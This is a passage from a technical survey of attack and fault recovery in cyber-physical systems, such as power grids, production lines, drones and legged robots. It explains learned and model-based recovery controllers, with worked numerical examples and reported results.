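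In *Sensor Attack Detection and Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee, Sokolsky and Kong recommend linear, quadratic or predictive planning when the model is trustworthy. When the model's errors affect the state estimates, they use neural networks that learn from sequences of data to reduce those errors.

### Overloaded power lines

The same kind of planning applies to power grids, where the danger is often heat. Zhang and colleagues note that thermal loading defines which grid states are safe. A line that carries too much current heats up, and if it disconnects, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. A chain of such failures is called a cascade.

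In 2020, Ma, Basumallik and colleagues proposed a predictive method to stop cascading failures in power grids during attacks. According to the summary on CPS-VO, a research portal for cyber-physical systems, the method allows for the detection delay and considers the effects of control actions over several steps, whereas earlier methods optimised a single step. In case studies on standard test grids with 30 and 200 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect), it withstood coordinated attacks and limited cascades efficiently.

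Repeated planning can also compensate for a wrong model in power grids. In an invented example, a line rated for 100 megawatts carries 120. The model predicts that moving 1 megawatt of generation from one power station to another reduces the load on the line by 0.5 megawatts. The true reduction is only 0.4 megawatts, and the model is wrong because the operators misidentified the location of a fault.

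The software moves 40 megawatts, which its model predicts will reduce the load to 100, but the load falls only to 104. Moving another 8 megawatts brings it to 100.8, and another 1.6 brings it to about 100.2. Each move misses the target, but the error shrinks from 4 megawatts to about 0.2 in three moves.

This works only if the model correctly predicts whether moving generation raises or lowers the load on the line, and if the reading from the line is genuine. If the fault had changed the grid so that moving generation increased the load, each correction would make the overload worse. If an attacker made the line appear to carry 95 megawatts, the software would not act.

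### Paths that avoid further actuator attacks

A recovery plan does not work if the attacker can change its commands before they reach the machine. Zhang and colleagues assume either that the actuators carry out the recovery commands or that the machine has spare actuators. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* removes this assumption for one kind of attack, in systems that move between distinct states, such as production lines.

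In these systems, a controller called the supervisor prevents dangerous steps by disabling events such as "open the gate". It cannot disable other events, such as a part arriving. The attacker can re-enable some of the events the supervisor has disabled. The paper calls a state vulnerable if one of these events is possible there.

The system operates without extra restrictions until the supervisor detects an attack. It then has to reach a robust region, a set of states that are neither unsafe nor vulnerable. A recovery path must meet four conditions:

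1. It ends in the robust region.
2. It passes through no unsafe or vulnerable state.
3. At no point on the path can a series of uncontrollable events take the system to an unsafe or vulnerable state.
4. If an uncontrollable event takes the system off the path, there is another path from the new state that meets all four conditions.

Suppose an attacker opens a gate on a production line and lets a part into a full storage area. The supervisor could return the line to its starting position, but the attacker could open the gate again from there. A better path moves the part to a side station and continues production with machines that don't use the gate. If a part on the belt could slide back to the gate along the way, the path would violate the third condition.

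Other methods for such systems return the line to its initial state, which leaves it open to the same attack, or assume that someone isolates the attacker immediately after detection. Some rely on a fallback controller immune to attack. The 2025 method needs none of these measures because the attacker can remain connected but has no useful event to enable.

The paths don't always exist. The conditions apply from the moment of detection, so if the attacker's first action takes the system directly into another vulnerable state, recovery in this sense is impossible. The method also assumes that, after detecting an attack, the supervisor can still prevent harm by disabling an event the attacker can't re-enable. Designers have to supply the robust region themselves, and it tends to be smaller when an attacker can enable more events. If every product has to pass through the vulnerable gate, the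 robust region may contain little more than states in which the production line is stopped.

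## Training a recovery controller in advance

Planning a manoeuvre during an emergency requires a good model and a fast computer, and many machines lack one or both. Engineers can instead train a recovery controller beforehand, so that the computer only has to evaluate a neural network when an attack comes. Lu and colleagues link learned recovery to systems with unknown dynamics. In *Learn-to-Respond*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that planning for a complex system may also take too long.

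A less drastic option is to learn the model and keep the planner. As Lu and colleagues describe it, Ma and co-workers fitted a linear model of a power grid to data from normal operation and used it for planning. In one simulation, line 22 was under attack but the software wrongly identified line 27 as the target. The planner with the fitted model cleared the overload, but the one with a fixed model did not. Other designs learn the recovery commands as well.

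### Corrections to an ordinary controller

*Learn-to-Recover* (Fei, Tu and colleagues, 2020) keeps a quadcopter's conventional controller and trains a policy that adds a correction to each of the four motor commands. The policy runs all the time, so it needs no alarm to activate it and has no detection delay. It is also small, with 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 96 units and four outputs, or about 11,700 weights. Running it 500 times a second takes roughly 6 million multiplications per second, a light load for a modern microcontroller.

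The reward is

r = 1 / ((f_s + f_c)² + ε)

f_s = w₁‖position error‖ + w₂‖speed‖ + w₃‖orientation error‖ + w₄‖rotation rate‖

f_c = w₅‖correction‖ + w₆‖rate of change of the correction‖

where each w is a weight. The stability cost, f_s, is zero when the drone hovers motionless in the right place. The speed and rotation terms matter because a drone that swings back and forth through the right place has a small position error but isn't stable. The control cost, f_c, discourages large or jerky corrections, so the policy leaves the ordinary controller alone when nothing is wrong. The small number ε prevents division by zero and caps the reward at 1/ε.

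If ε is 0.01, the reward is 0.25 for a total cost of 2, 0.99 for a cost of 1, 50 for a cost of 0.1 and 100 for a perfect hover. Halving a large deviation therefore adds almost nothing to the reward compared with perfecting a hover. This reward suits a drone that an attack has only just begun to disturb better than one that is already far away.

Fei and colleagues trained the policy in simulation, in episodes of up to five seconds. In three quarters of the episodes, the simulator replaced one signal with a random constant: a motor setting between 70% and 80% of full throttle, a position of up to 1 metre, a tilt of 30 to 40 degrees, or a rotation rate of up to 180 degrees per second. The policy and the ordinary controller received the false value, but the software calculated the reward from the true state, which is always available in simulation.

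The researchers compared the policy with two conventional methods in simulation and on a real quadcopter. One detects a fault and then compensates for it, though in these tests it had no spare sensors to use. The other is a robust controller, which treats faults as disturbances. The table gives the largest sideways error over 10 seconds, averaged over five flights.

| Attack | Detect and compensate | Robust controller | Learned policy |
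|---|---|---|---|
| Motor stuck at 80% throttle | 8.47 m | 3.41 m | 0.06 m |
| Motor signal cut by 10% | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.22 m |
| Tilt reading wrong by 32° | 22.2 m | 38.1 m | 0.05 m |
| Tilt reading stuck at zero | 2.75 m | 0.01 m | 0.23 m |
| Rotation reading stuck at 90° per second | 0.42 m | 4.06 m | 0.15 m |
| Position reading wrong by 0.5 m | 0.50 m | 1.88 m | 0.07 m |

The policy did far better than the conventional methods against the severe attacks and somewhat worse against mild ones, which those methods could model accurately. It had learned to let the drone spin about a nearly constant axis when a motor was stuck, a way of flying a damaged quadcopter that other researchers had already worked out mathematically.

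Most of the false values in these tests were no larger than those in training, although some attacks were new kinds, such as multiplying a reading by ten. Fei and colleagues didn't test a dead motor, because their drone needed 71% of its thrust to hover. Ten seconds is also too short to reveal a slow drift.

Training the policy required equations, although the policy doesn't need them in flight. The researchers weighed and measured the drone's parts, modelled its motors and propellers, and built a simulator whose predictions over 0.2 seconds were within 10% of the real drone's behaviour. They also varied the mass and other properties at random during training so that the policy wouldn't depend on exact values. If a machine can't be simulated, the policy would have to learn from real failures, and Lu and colleagues list the large amount of training data that reinforcement learning needs as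 a drawback.

### Two networks that predict sequences

*Learn-to-Respond* uses recorded data instead of a reward. Its system, SeqRec, has two networks that each turn one sequence into another. In each, an encoder compresses the input sequence into a list of numbers, and a decoder expands that list into the output sequence.

The first network estimates the state from trusted readings taken before the attack and the commands sent since. It estimates every step of the detection delay at once, which limits the build-up of errors that affects step-by-step prediction. If the attack began at step 100 and the alarm came at step 120, the network fills in all 20 missing steps. Like DeLorean, SeqRec then replaces only the false readings.

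The second network takes these repaired states, the recent commands and the target states, and outputs a sequence of future commands. As in model predictive control, the machine carries out only the first command, and the network computes a new sequence at the next step. SeqRec can therefore use new readings from the intact sensors throughout the manoeuvre.

The researchers tested SeqRec on linear and nonlinear simulations, on a detailed simulator that runs the ArduPilot drone software, and on a real four-wheeled vehicle. They report that it recovered these systems effectively and efficiently. The method relies on a separate detector to identify which sensors are giving false readings and when the attack began.

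For the second network, control is a forecasting problem, so it learns which commands usually go with which movements. This works if the recordings include recoveries from large deviations. Recordings of smooth, normal driving contain few of these, so a network trained on them might give unreliable commands when the system needs to recover.

SeqRec's task ends when the estimated state enters the target set, and its designers leave control after that point to other work. The handover remains a concern, and the seminar slides for CySER's *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks* (2025) include the question of how to keep a system safe and stable if it switches context during recovery.

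### A reward for reaching the target soonest

ASAP-Phi, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains a controller to satisfy a formal condition as quickly as possible. The reward is a robustness score while the condition is false, and a constant, R, much larger than any score, once it is true.

The constant matters because the plain score can favour a slow recovery. Suppose a car has 20 steps in which to reach the road shoulder. A fast route crosses the lanes at a sharp angle, scores −5 for three steps and then satisfies the condition by a margin of 0.1. A slow route scores −1 for six steps and ends with a margin of 0.5. Without discounting, the totals are

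| Reward once the condition is true | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| The plain score | −15 + 17 × 0.1 = −13.3 | −6 + 14 × 0.5 = 1 |
| R = 2 | −15 + 17 × 2 = 19 | −6 + 14 × 2 = 22 |
| R = 100 | −15 + 17 × 100 = 1,685 | −6 + 14 × 100 = 1,394 |

In this example, three extra steps on the shoulder are worth 3R, so R has to exceed 3 for them to outweigh the 9 points lost on the way. With R = 100 they are worth 300, and with R = 2 only 6.

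If the episode ends on arrival and the car receives R only once, discounting has to make the car prefer arriving sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth 97.0 after three steps and 94.1 after six. That difference of 2.9 is less than the 9 points, so R would have to be a little over 300 to make up for them.

Lu and colleagues report a proof that the reward encourages fast satisfaction even when the dynamics are unknown, whichever learning algorithm engineers use. The construction requires the scores to be finite and the constant to be far above the highest score. The proof concerns which behaviour earns the most reward, but training can still produce a policy that earns less.

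In the experiments, ASAP-Phi succeeded in more than half of the attempts in every case. It usually beat both the plain robustness score and a reward based on distances to the target and to obstacles. The plain score did slightly better on a task with a bicycle model, though, and the distance reward did slightly better with a motor that had 15 steps to reach its target. A success rate just above 50% would be low for a controller whose only purpose is to handle emergencies.

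### Recovery that obeys the mission's rules

The fastest recovery may take a drone through a building or forbidden airspace. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) show this by testing the *Learn-to-Recover* method on a simulated drone flying at 30 metres with instructions to stay above 25. When they falsified its gyroscope readings, the learned policy prevented a crash but let the drone sink to 15 metres. When they falsified its satellite position, the drone crossed its geofence, the virtual boundary around its permitted area.

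*PID-Piper* (2021), an earlier system from the same laboratory, also aimed to complete the mission as well as avoid a crash. Drones usually fly with a PID controller, which computes commands from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Tutorial slides from USENIX (2025) call this compensation-based error correction. If an attacker shifts the position reading by 20 metres, the controller issues commands to correct an error that doesn't exist. PID-Piper adds a learned feed-forward controller, which relies more on the planned movement than on the measured error. It imitates the PID controller in normal flight, monitors it, and takes over during an attack. On six vehicles, three of them real, the system completed 83% of missions under attack, with no false alarms and low overhead.

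SpecGuard includes the mission's rules in the reward. Engineers translate 12 rules from the drone's autopilot software into signal temporal logic by hand. The training software then scores each rule with an S-shaped curve and adds up the scores. For an obstacle at distance d that must stay more than 5 metres away, the score is 1 beyond 5 metres, and closer than that it is

2 / (1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1

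For a drone that must stay within 10 metres of its path, a deviation of b metres scores 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − 10))) if b is at most 10, and 0 if b is greater.

With k = 1, a drone on its path but 4 metres from a wall scores −0.46 for distance and 1 for position, or 0.54 in total. Swerving 8 metres to get clear of the wall raises the total to 1.88, with 1 for distance and 0.88 for position. A reward based only on whether each rule held would be the same for deviations of 1 metre and 9 metres. In 500 simulated missions without attacks, controllers trained on such a reward violated about 25% of the specifications, while those trained on the graded reward violated none.

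SpecGuard first learns to fly without attacks, then trains against a second learning agent that chooses the timing and strength of attacks and gains whatever SpecGuard loses. A false satellite position can be wrong by 50 metres in any direction, and training on every possible error would take too long. SpecGuard therefore receives a state reconstructed with the method from DeLorean and only has to learn to handle the smaller errors that remain.

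*Secure Control Systems* (2024) sets up a similar contest over a flying robot's commands instead of its sensors. One learned agent falsifies the commands to disrupt the robot's tracking with minimal effort, and another learns to restore the tracking.

Dash and colleagues trained SpecGuard both as a permanent main controller and as a reserve that takes over after an alarm. The reserve learned in about 5 hours, compared with 20 for the main controller, and recovered vehicles three times as fast. Its task is easier because it doesn't also have to learn ordinary flight.

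They tested the reserve against false readings from six kinds of sensor, one at a time, and compared it with five earlier methods. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle came within 5 metres of its last waypoint without crashing or stalling. Against obvious attacks, SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1% of missions and the earlier methods in 37.5% to 46%. The table shows the results for stealthy attacks, from 1,200 simulated missions per method. The last column gives the share of the attacker's intended rule violations that occurred.

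| Method | Successful recoveries | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| DeLorean | 43% | 69.5% |
| PID-Piper | 39.8% | 70% |
| Software sensors | 35% | 81% |
| Learn-to-Recover | 17% | 90% |
| UnRocker | 17% | 86% |

SpecGuard never caused a collision, even in the missions it failed. Under obvious attacks, at least 81% of the earlier methods' failed missions ended in a collision.

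These comparisons put the earlier methods at a disadvantage. UnRocker removes acoustic noise and does not address false satellite positions. Learn-to-Recover was originally trained with position errors of at most 1 metre, while the tests used errors of up to 50 metres. DeLorean and PID-Piper had both done far better in their own evaluations, although DeLorean's paths had no obstacles. The laboratory that ran the comparisons also developed these two methods, so unfamiliarity with them is unlikely to explain the drop. A recovery controller's success rate appears to depend as much on the surroundings and rules used in the test as on the controller.

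Two further experiments tested SpecGuard's parts separately. When the original controller used reconstructed readings, only 45.8% of missions succeeded. A learned controller trained without reconstruction had a rule violation rate of 67.9%, five times SpecGuard's, and half its success rate. The trained controller therefore helps a great deal, but only when another component has already removed most of the attack from its inputs.

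Dash and colleagues also tested SpecGuard on a real drone and a real rover, running 20 missions with each and adding the false readings in software. The drone completed 18 missions and the rover all 20, with delays of about 6% to 7%. SpecGuard increased processor time by 15.3% on the drone and 13.7% on the rover, about twice the increase from DeLorean. Twenty missions give only a rough estimate of reliability, since a rover that fails one mission in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

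### Attacks outside the training

Training against an attack agent prepares the controller for attacks that the agent can carry out. SpecGuard's threat model includes only attacks on one sensor at a time. When the researchers attacked the satellite receiver and the gyroscope together in 600 missions, SpecGuard failed to prevent rule violations in 24% of cases, almost twice the usual rate. The researchers argue that such attacks are difficult to carry out on a moving vehicle. New surroundings had less effect. The violation rate was 14% for a controller trained in suburbs and tested among tall buildings, and 12% for one trained among tall buildings and tested in suburbs.

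In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2026) try to make a drone's controller less dependent on particular attacks. In the first stage of training, the network receives information about the attack that would be unavailable in flight, and learns an internal description of the drone's true physical state. In the second stage, transfer learning adapts this description to work without that information. This method avoids repeated rounds of training against an attacker. The 2025 version of *ARMOR* reports safe and stable flight and promising results against attacks absent from training, but leaves theoretical safety guarantees to future work. *ASGARD* (2026) continues this research by proposing a reinforcement-learning guard for a drone's actions.

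### Learning when to take over

In most of these designs, a separate detector triggers recovery. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train the trigger too. They address robots that might damage themselves while learning a task, rather than attacks, but the structure resembles Simplex with every part learned. A task policy pursues the goal, a recovery policy steers away from danger, and a third network, the safety critic, selects which policy controls the robot.

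The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s already violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If the task policy proposes an action whose Q exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The discount γ determines how early this happens. With γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, a collision that is certain to happen triggers the switch when it is five steps away (0.8⁵ = 0.33) but not when it is six steps away (0.8⁶ = 0.26).

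The critic needs examples of violations in its training data to learn to predict them. The researchers collected these examples in advance, for instance by driving a simulated robot straight at the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm must pull out one block without toppling the others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Training continues while the robot works, but leaving out the advance training did much more harm than leaving out these later updates.

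Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations. On six simulated tasks, *Recovery RL* achieved a ratio 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, its ratio was 3 times that of the next best method, with three training runs for each method.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avert it. The researchers find this encouraging because the critic could trigger a call to a human instead. The result is more worrying for a drone with only a second to spare, because a human may not be able to respond in time.

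### One learned component rescuing another

A trained recovery controller is itself a neural network, and it isn't guaranteed to issue sensible commands in unfamiliar conditions. If the main controller is also a neural network, both may fail under the same conditions.

The risk depends on how often the main controller and the recovery controller fail together. Suppose a learned driving controller fails on one trip in 1,000, and its recovery controller fails in one of every ten tests. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10,000. But if the trips on which the main controller fails are so unusual that the recovery controller fails on half of them, both fail on one trip in 2,000. Tests that start from ordinary conditions would not reveal this higher rate. The two controllers can also share errors if they were trained in the same simulator, or both act on the same false sensor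 reading.

Little direct evidence shows how serious the problem is, because Learn-to-Recover, PID-Piper and SpecGuard's reserve controller all backed up conventional controllers. *Recovery RL* paired two learned policies, but without an attacker. The best reply to the objection is that a recovery controller is trained on emergencies. A damaged drone spinning about one axis is far outside the training of a network that has only learned to follow waypoints, but it was an ordinary part of training for Fei and colleagues' policy. This argument is weaker when the emergency is also outside the recovery controller's training.

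Engineers can also limit what the recovery controller can do. The last layer of the Learn-to-Recover policy can only produce values within a fixed range, which caps each correction, though nobody has proved that the cap keeps the drone safe. A stronger safeguard is to check the controller's plan before the machine carries it out, as Black-Box Simplex did for neural networks that steered simulated F-16s away from each other. Those tests involved no attacks and assumed an accurate model. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise note that *Recovery RL* could have theoretical guarantees similar to those of earlier work if engineers knew the dynamics and a set of states in which the system can always stay safe.

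A verified limit therefore requires a model, which learned recovery was meant to avoid, but a guard can use a much cruder model than a planner needs. To keep a drone from hitting the ground, it may be enough to know that the drone can always slow its fall by at least 4 metres per second squared. A drone falling at 6 metres per second then needs at most 6² / (2 × 4) = 4.5 metres to stop, so the guard can override the learned controller before the height drops below 4.5 metres plus a margin for delay. Like a verified fallback, the guard still needs trustworthy readings.

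## Adapting the controller during operation

A recovery controller usually takes over briefly and then returns control to the regular controller. After lasting damage, the regular controller may never be fit to resume, because it learned to control an undamaged machine. If the designers didn't foresee the damage, the controller has to adapt while the machine is running.

### Trial and error

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in Nature in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues enabled a damaged six-legged robot to find a new way of walking without diagnosing the damage. The robot has 18 motors and a gait defined by 36 numbers. Ordinary optimisation over all 36 numbers on the damaged robot found no gait that worked, so the researchers did most of the search beforehand, in simulation.

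Six numbers described each gait, one for the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values per leg, there were 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The software searched for the fastest gait for each combination. After millions of simulated attempts, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds. A gait that hardly uses the middle left leg may still work when that leg is missing, even though nobody designed it for that purpose.

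When the robot detects a drop in performance, it searches the map:

1. It picks a gait with a high predicted speed, a very uncertain one, or a compromise between the two.
2. It walks with that gait and measures its speed with a depth camera.
3. It corrects the prediction for that gait and for similar gaits.
4. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere in the map.

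After a first test of gait a, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction for any gait x is

new prediction(x) = old prediction(x) + k × (measured speed of a − old prediction for a)

where k is 1 if x is the same gait and approaches 0 for very different gaits. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.29 for a similar gait B and 0.25 for a different gait C. The robot tries A and manages only 0.05. If k is 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, the predictions fall to 0.065 for B and 0.225 for C. One failed test has nearly ruled out B as well. If C then reaches 0.22 and no other prediction is above 0.24, the search ends.

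The table gives median speeds in metres per second, from 40 runs per condition. The standard gait is a common one designed by hand.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

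With damaged legs, the robot regained between 53% and 75% of its intact speed. The search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds, and 5% of runs took longer than 134 seconds. The same method worked on an eight-joint robot arm across 14 kinds of damage. The arm usually got within 5 centimetres of its target in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

A six-legged robot on a laboratory floor can tolerate eight bad attempts, but a drone with a broken rotor may crash during the first. Each attempt also moves the robot, possibly towards an obstacle. A later method, reset-free trial and error, uses a similar map but also learns a model of the damaged robot and plans the robot's next actions with a tree search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes how this method accounts for uncertainty in its predictions.

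### Inferring the damage from recent motion

More recent controllers avoid the search. An encoder network takes the latest readings and commands and computes a short list of numbers, z, that describes how the machine currently responds to commands. The policy network receives z along with the normal readings. The weights of both networks stay fixed during operation, so the controller adapts only through changes in z. Engineers train the networks in simulation, where they choose the damage and so have the right answer for every example.

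In the simplest design, z is the strength of each joint. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each simulated joint a health value h between 0 and 1, and the joint carries out h times the command. A network estimates h from the last ten steps, so the policy can shift work to stronger joints. For a simulated two-legged robot walking on flat ground, the average return was 14.9 with ordinary training, 16.9 with training on damaged joints, and 52.1 with training on the same damage plus the health estimates. A simulated arm's success rate at stacking cubes rose from 12.2% to 27.4%.

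This kind of inference depends on the machine using the damaged part. A joint given a command of zero produces zero output whether it works or has failed, so the encoder may not detect a weak joint until the policy has to use it.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone controller that infers a weakened motor from one second of flight. As in Learn-to-Recover, a learned policy adds to the commands of a conventional controller. The researchers capped the policy's contribution at 20% of the conventional command. In 100 simulated flights with up to 36% less thrust from one motor, the drone succeeded in 95%, compared with 86% with an earlier type of encoder and 53% with the conventional controller alone. Success meant staying within 17 centimetres of the target for at least one second,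 which is a short test when the damage is lasting. The tests didn't include complete motor failure.

In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly a drone fast through a series of waypoints, which requires replanning the route as well as keeping the drone stable. The training covered losses of up to 50% of one rotor's maximum thrust. The table shows success rates on 100 random simulated courses.

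| Thrust lost on one rotor | Policy trained without faults | Policy trained on varied faults, no encoder | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | over 96% | nearly 100% |
| 45% | 11% | over 96% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 31% | over 70% |

Varied training was almost enough within the range it covered. The encoder's main benefit was beyond that range, although it also shortened flight times.

The researchers replaced one propeller on a real drone with a smaller one. The drone completed both test courses with each of three replacements, including one that lost about 70% of its thrust when hovering. The fault was present from take-off, so these six flights didn't test a sudden failure. In a separate test, they attached magnets to the drone while it hovered between courses, raising its mass from 330 to 550 grams, and it flew on without landing. A motion-capture system supplied accurate positions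 throughout, which a drone outdoors would not have.

A rotor that stops completely is harder to handle because the drone starts to spin rapidly. The drone in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) flew through cluttered rooms and forests after rotor failures. It carried a laser scanner, and four plates counteracted its spin. It used fault diagnosis and model predictive control instead of a learned policy, so its success doesn't show that a learned policy could cope with the same failure.

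Walking robots offer better evidence about sudden, complete failures. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) cut the power to single joints of a 68-kilogram four-legged robot while it walked. During training, the critic received the true state of every joint, and the actor learned to reproduce the critic's internal description from ordinary sensor readings. Three consecutive sets of readings, spanning 40 milliseconds, were enough for this. Most of the benefit came from using two sets instead of one, because the change between readings shows how a joint responds.

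The policy also controls how fast the robot steps, because a heavy robot can't prevent a fall with the quick corrective steps that small robots use. After a knee failure, the robot often switched to walking on three legs, while a leg with a failed hip joint could still help with balance. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs and crossed ramps with a failed joint. The real robot kept walking after a knee failure, but only on flat ground and without sensing the terrain.

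A controller must compensate differently for a locked joint than for a weak one. *FT-WBC* (2026) models a weak joint by scaling its torque and a locked one by keeping its commanded position within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed angle. The researchers trained their controller mainly on weakened joints but tested it on locked ones too. They increased the share of nearly complete failures during training because random sampling produces too few.

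### Retraining during flight

An encoder can respond quickly if the new conditions resemble those in its training. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), a real drone recovered from wind in a familiar direction in about one second by updating z. A method that had to fit a new model of the wind took about five seconds.

If the conditions are new, the policy may have to change. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) uses data from the last 2 to 5 seconds of flight to train a network that corrects the simulator's errors. It then retrains the policy in the corrected simulator, and repeats both steps every 5 seconds. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), each update took about 9 seconds on a ground workstation, 3 for the model and 6 for the policy. The drone started at a cautious 2.0 metres per second and reached 7.3 after about 100 seconds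 of learning.

These times matter because the controller has to adapt before the recovery deadline. The car approaching a stopped queue had 2.75 seconds before it had to brake, so an encoder that needs one second could help it, but a five-second update would finish too late. Retraining suits a damaged machine that is already stable, perhaps because a fallback controller is holding it, and has to keep working for the rest of the mission. A drone that relies on a workstation to adapt also can't do so if an attacker blocks the radio link.

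### An ensemble that trains itself

When a sensor breaks, the policy has to learn the right commands for readings it has never received, usually with nobody there to supply them. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) get these commands from the controller itself. Their controller is an ensemble, a group of networks that perform the same task. Each network receives a different random selection of the readings, so a broken sensor disturbs only the networks that use it.

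Each member n proposes an action μₙ and a variance σₙ², which is small if the member is confident. The software starts with the first member's proposal and adds the others one at a time:

kₙ = σ̄²ₙ₋₁ / (σ̄²ₙ₋₁ + σₙ²)

μ̄ₙ = μ̄ₙ₋₁ + kₙ(μₙ − μ̄ₙ₋₁)

σ̄²ₙ = (1 − kₙ)σ̄²ₙ₋₁ + kₙσₙ²

The bars mark the combined result so far. Suppose the first member outputs 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and the second, disturbed by a broken sensor, outputs 0.8 with a variance of 0.09. Then k is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, and the consensus is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26, close to the output of the member with the lower variance.

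The ensemble's rule takes a weighted average of the variances, so the combined variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018. A standard Kalman filter, the usual method for combining uncertain estimates, would leave out the second term and give 0.009. It treats the estimates as independent, so each new one makes the result more certain. The ensemble's rule avoids false certainty when the members share errors, but it gives more weight to members that come late in the order. With five members of equal variance, the last has half the weight and the first a sixteenth, while the standard rule would give each a fifth. Lemmel and colleagues note that the order matters, but they kept it fixed and left choosing it to later work.

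After every step, the software trains each member towards the consensus. It minimises

−Σₙ (1 − k̄ₙ²) log p(μ̄ | μₙ, σₙ²)

where μ̄ is the final consensus, p is the probability density that member n assigns to it, and k̄ₙ compares the member's variance with the final one. The factor 1 − k̄ₙ² is 0.97 for the disturbed member in the example and 0.59 for the healthy one, so the disturbed member counts for more in training. The healthy member still moves slightly towards the wrong answer, because the consensus is 0.26 instead of 0.2.

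The members are recurrent networks, which use past readings as well as the latest ones. Training such a network normally means storing a sequence and replaying it. These networks instead learn with RFLO, an approximation that keeps a running record of how the weights have influenced the network's state, so the weights can change at every step while the machine operates.

The tests were all in simulation, with ensemble members trained on 50 recorded runs of a competent policy. In the first test, adding 0.1 to one joint-angle reading left a four-legged robot unable to walk. During 100 episodes of training in operation, ensembles whose members each received 50% or 70% of the readings recovered to nearly their original performance. An ensemble whose members all received every reading didn't recover, because the false reading disturbed every member and left no reliable consensus to learn from.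 Without training during operation, none of the ensembles recovered, so hiding readings isn't enough by itself.

When the researchers set another joint-angle reading to zero, the ensemble with 50% of the readings recovered only partly. In the third test, they gradually added noise to two readings of a simulated two-legged runner and never reset the runner. With the same ensemble, the runner went considerably farther before collapsing with training than without it.

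"Real-time" in the paper's title refers to how often the weights change. Recovery in the first test took many episodes, and the simulator reset the robot between them, but a real robot that has fallen over may not be able to try again.

The method also assumes that disturbed members output a high variance, but a neural network can be wrong about unfamiliar data and still output a low variance. If the second member in the example had also output a variance of 0.01, the consensus would have been 0.5.

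### Learning under a guard

A controller that learns during operation will sometimes issue bad commands, and one of them may cause the accident that recovery is meant to prevent. A Simplex arrangement, which keeps a verified controller ready to take over, can limit this risk. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses this arrangement to let a policy learn on a real robot.

The system has a "student", the learning policy, and a "teacher", a controller based on a physical model. The student may act only in an inner part of the safe set. If the robot must never tilt more than 20 degrees, for example, the inner limit might be 12. When the tilt reaches 12 degrees, the teacher takes over and steers towards a smaller tilt, such as 3.6 degrees. The student regains control once the robot is back inside the inner limit. The gap between 12 and 20 degrees allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving.

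At each takeover, the teacher updates its linear model for the robot's current state and computes a new control rule. The safety proof holds if the model's error stays below a known bound. Ice or rough ground could push the error past that bound, so an added mechanism estimates the error during operation and compensates for it.

The student also learns from the teacher's rescues. Each training batch mixes the student's own experience with the teacher's, and the teacher's share grows as the robot gets closer to its limits. Under one choice of settings, a batch of five contains three examples from the teacher when the safety indicator V is 0.6, and five when V reaches 1. Phan and colleagues found that training on a fallback's replacement commands didn't teach their pendulum networks to avoid danger. In Real-DRL, the student also practises by itself and the training favours dangerous situations,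 which may explain the better result.

Real-DRL kept a physical four-legged robot within its safety limits, while a policy trained to be safe in simulation did not, even when it continued learning on the robot. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student could walk safely with the teacher switched off. The robot with Real-DRL also withstood kicks, sudden pushes and a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped onto its back.

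In a simulated landscape with uneven ground and ice, Real-DRL reached all four waypoints in 45 seconds. The teacher alone took 56 seconds and used more energy. A version of Neural Simplex ended in a collision, and another guarded design fell over.

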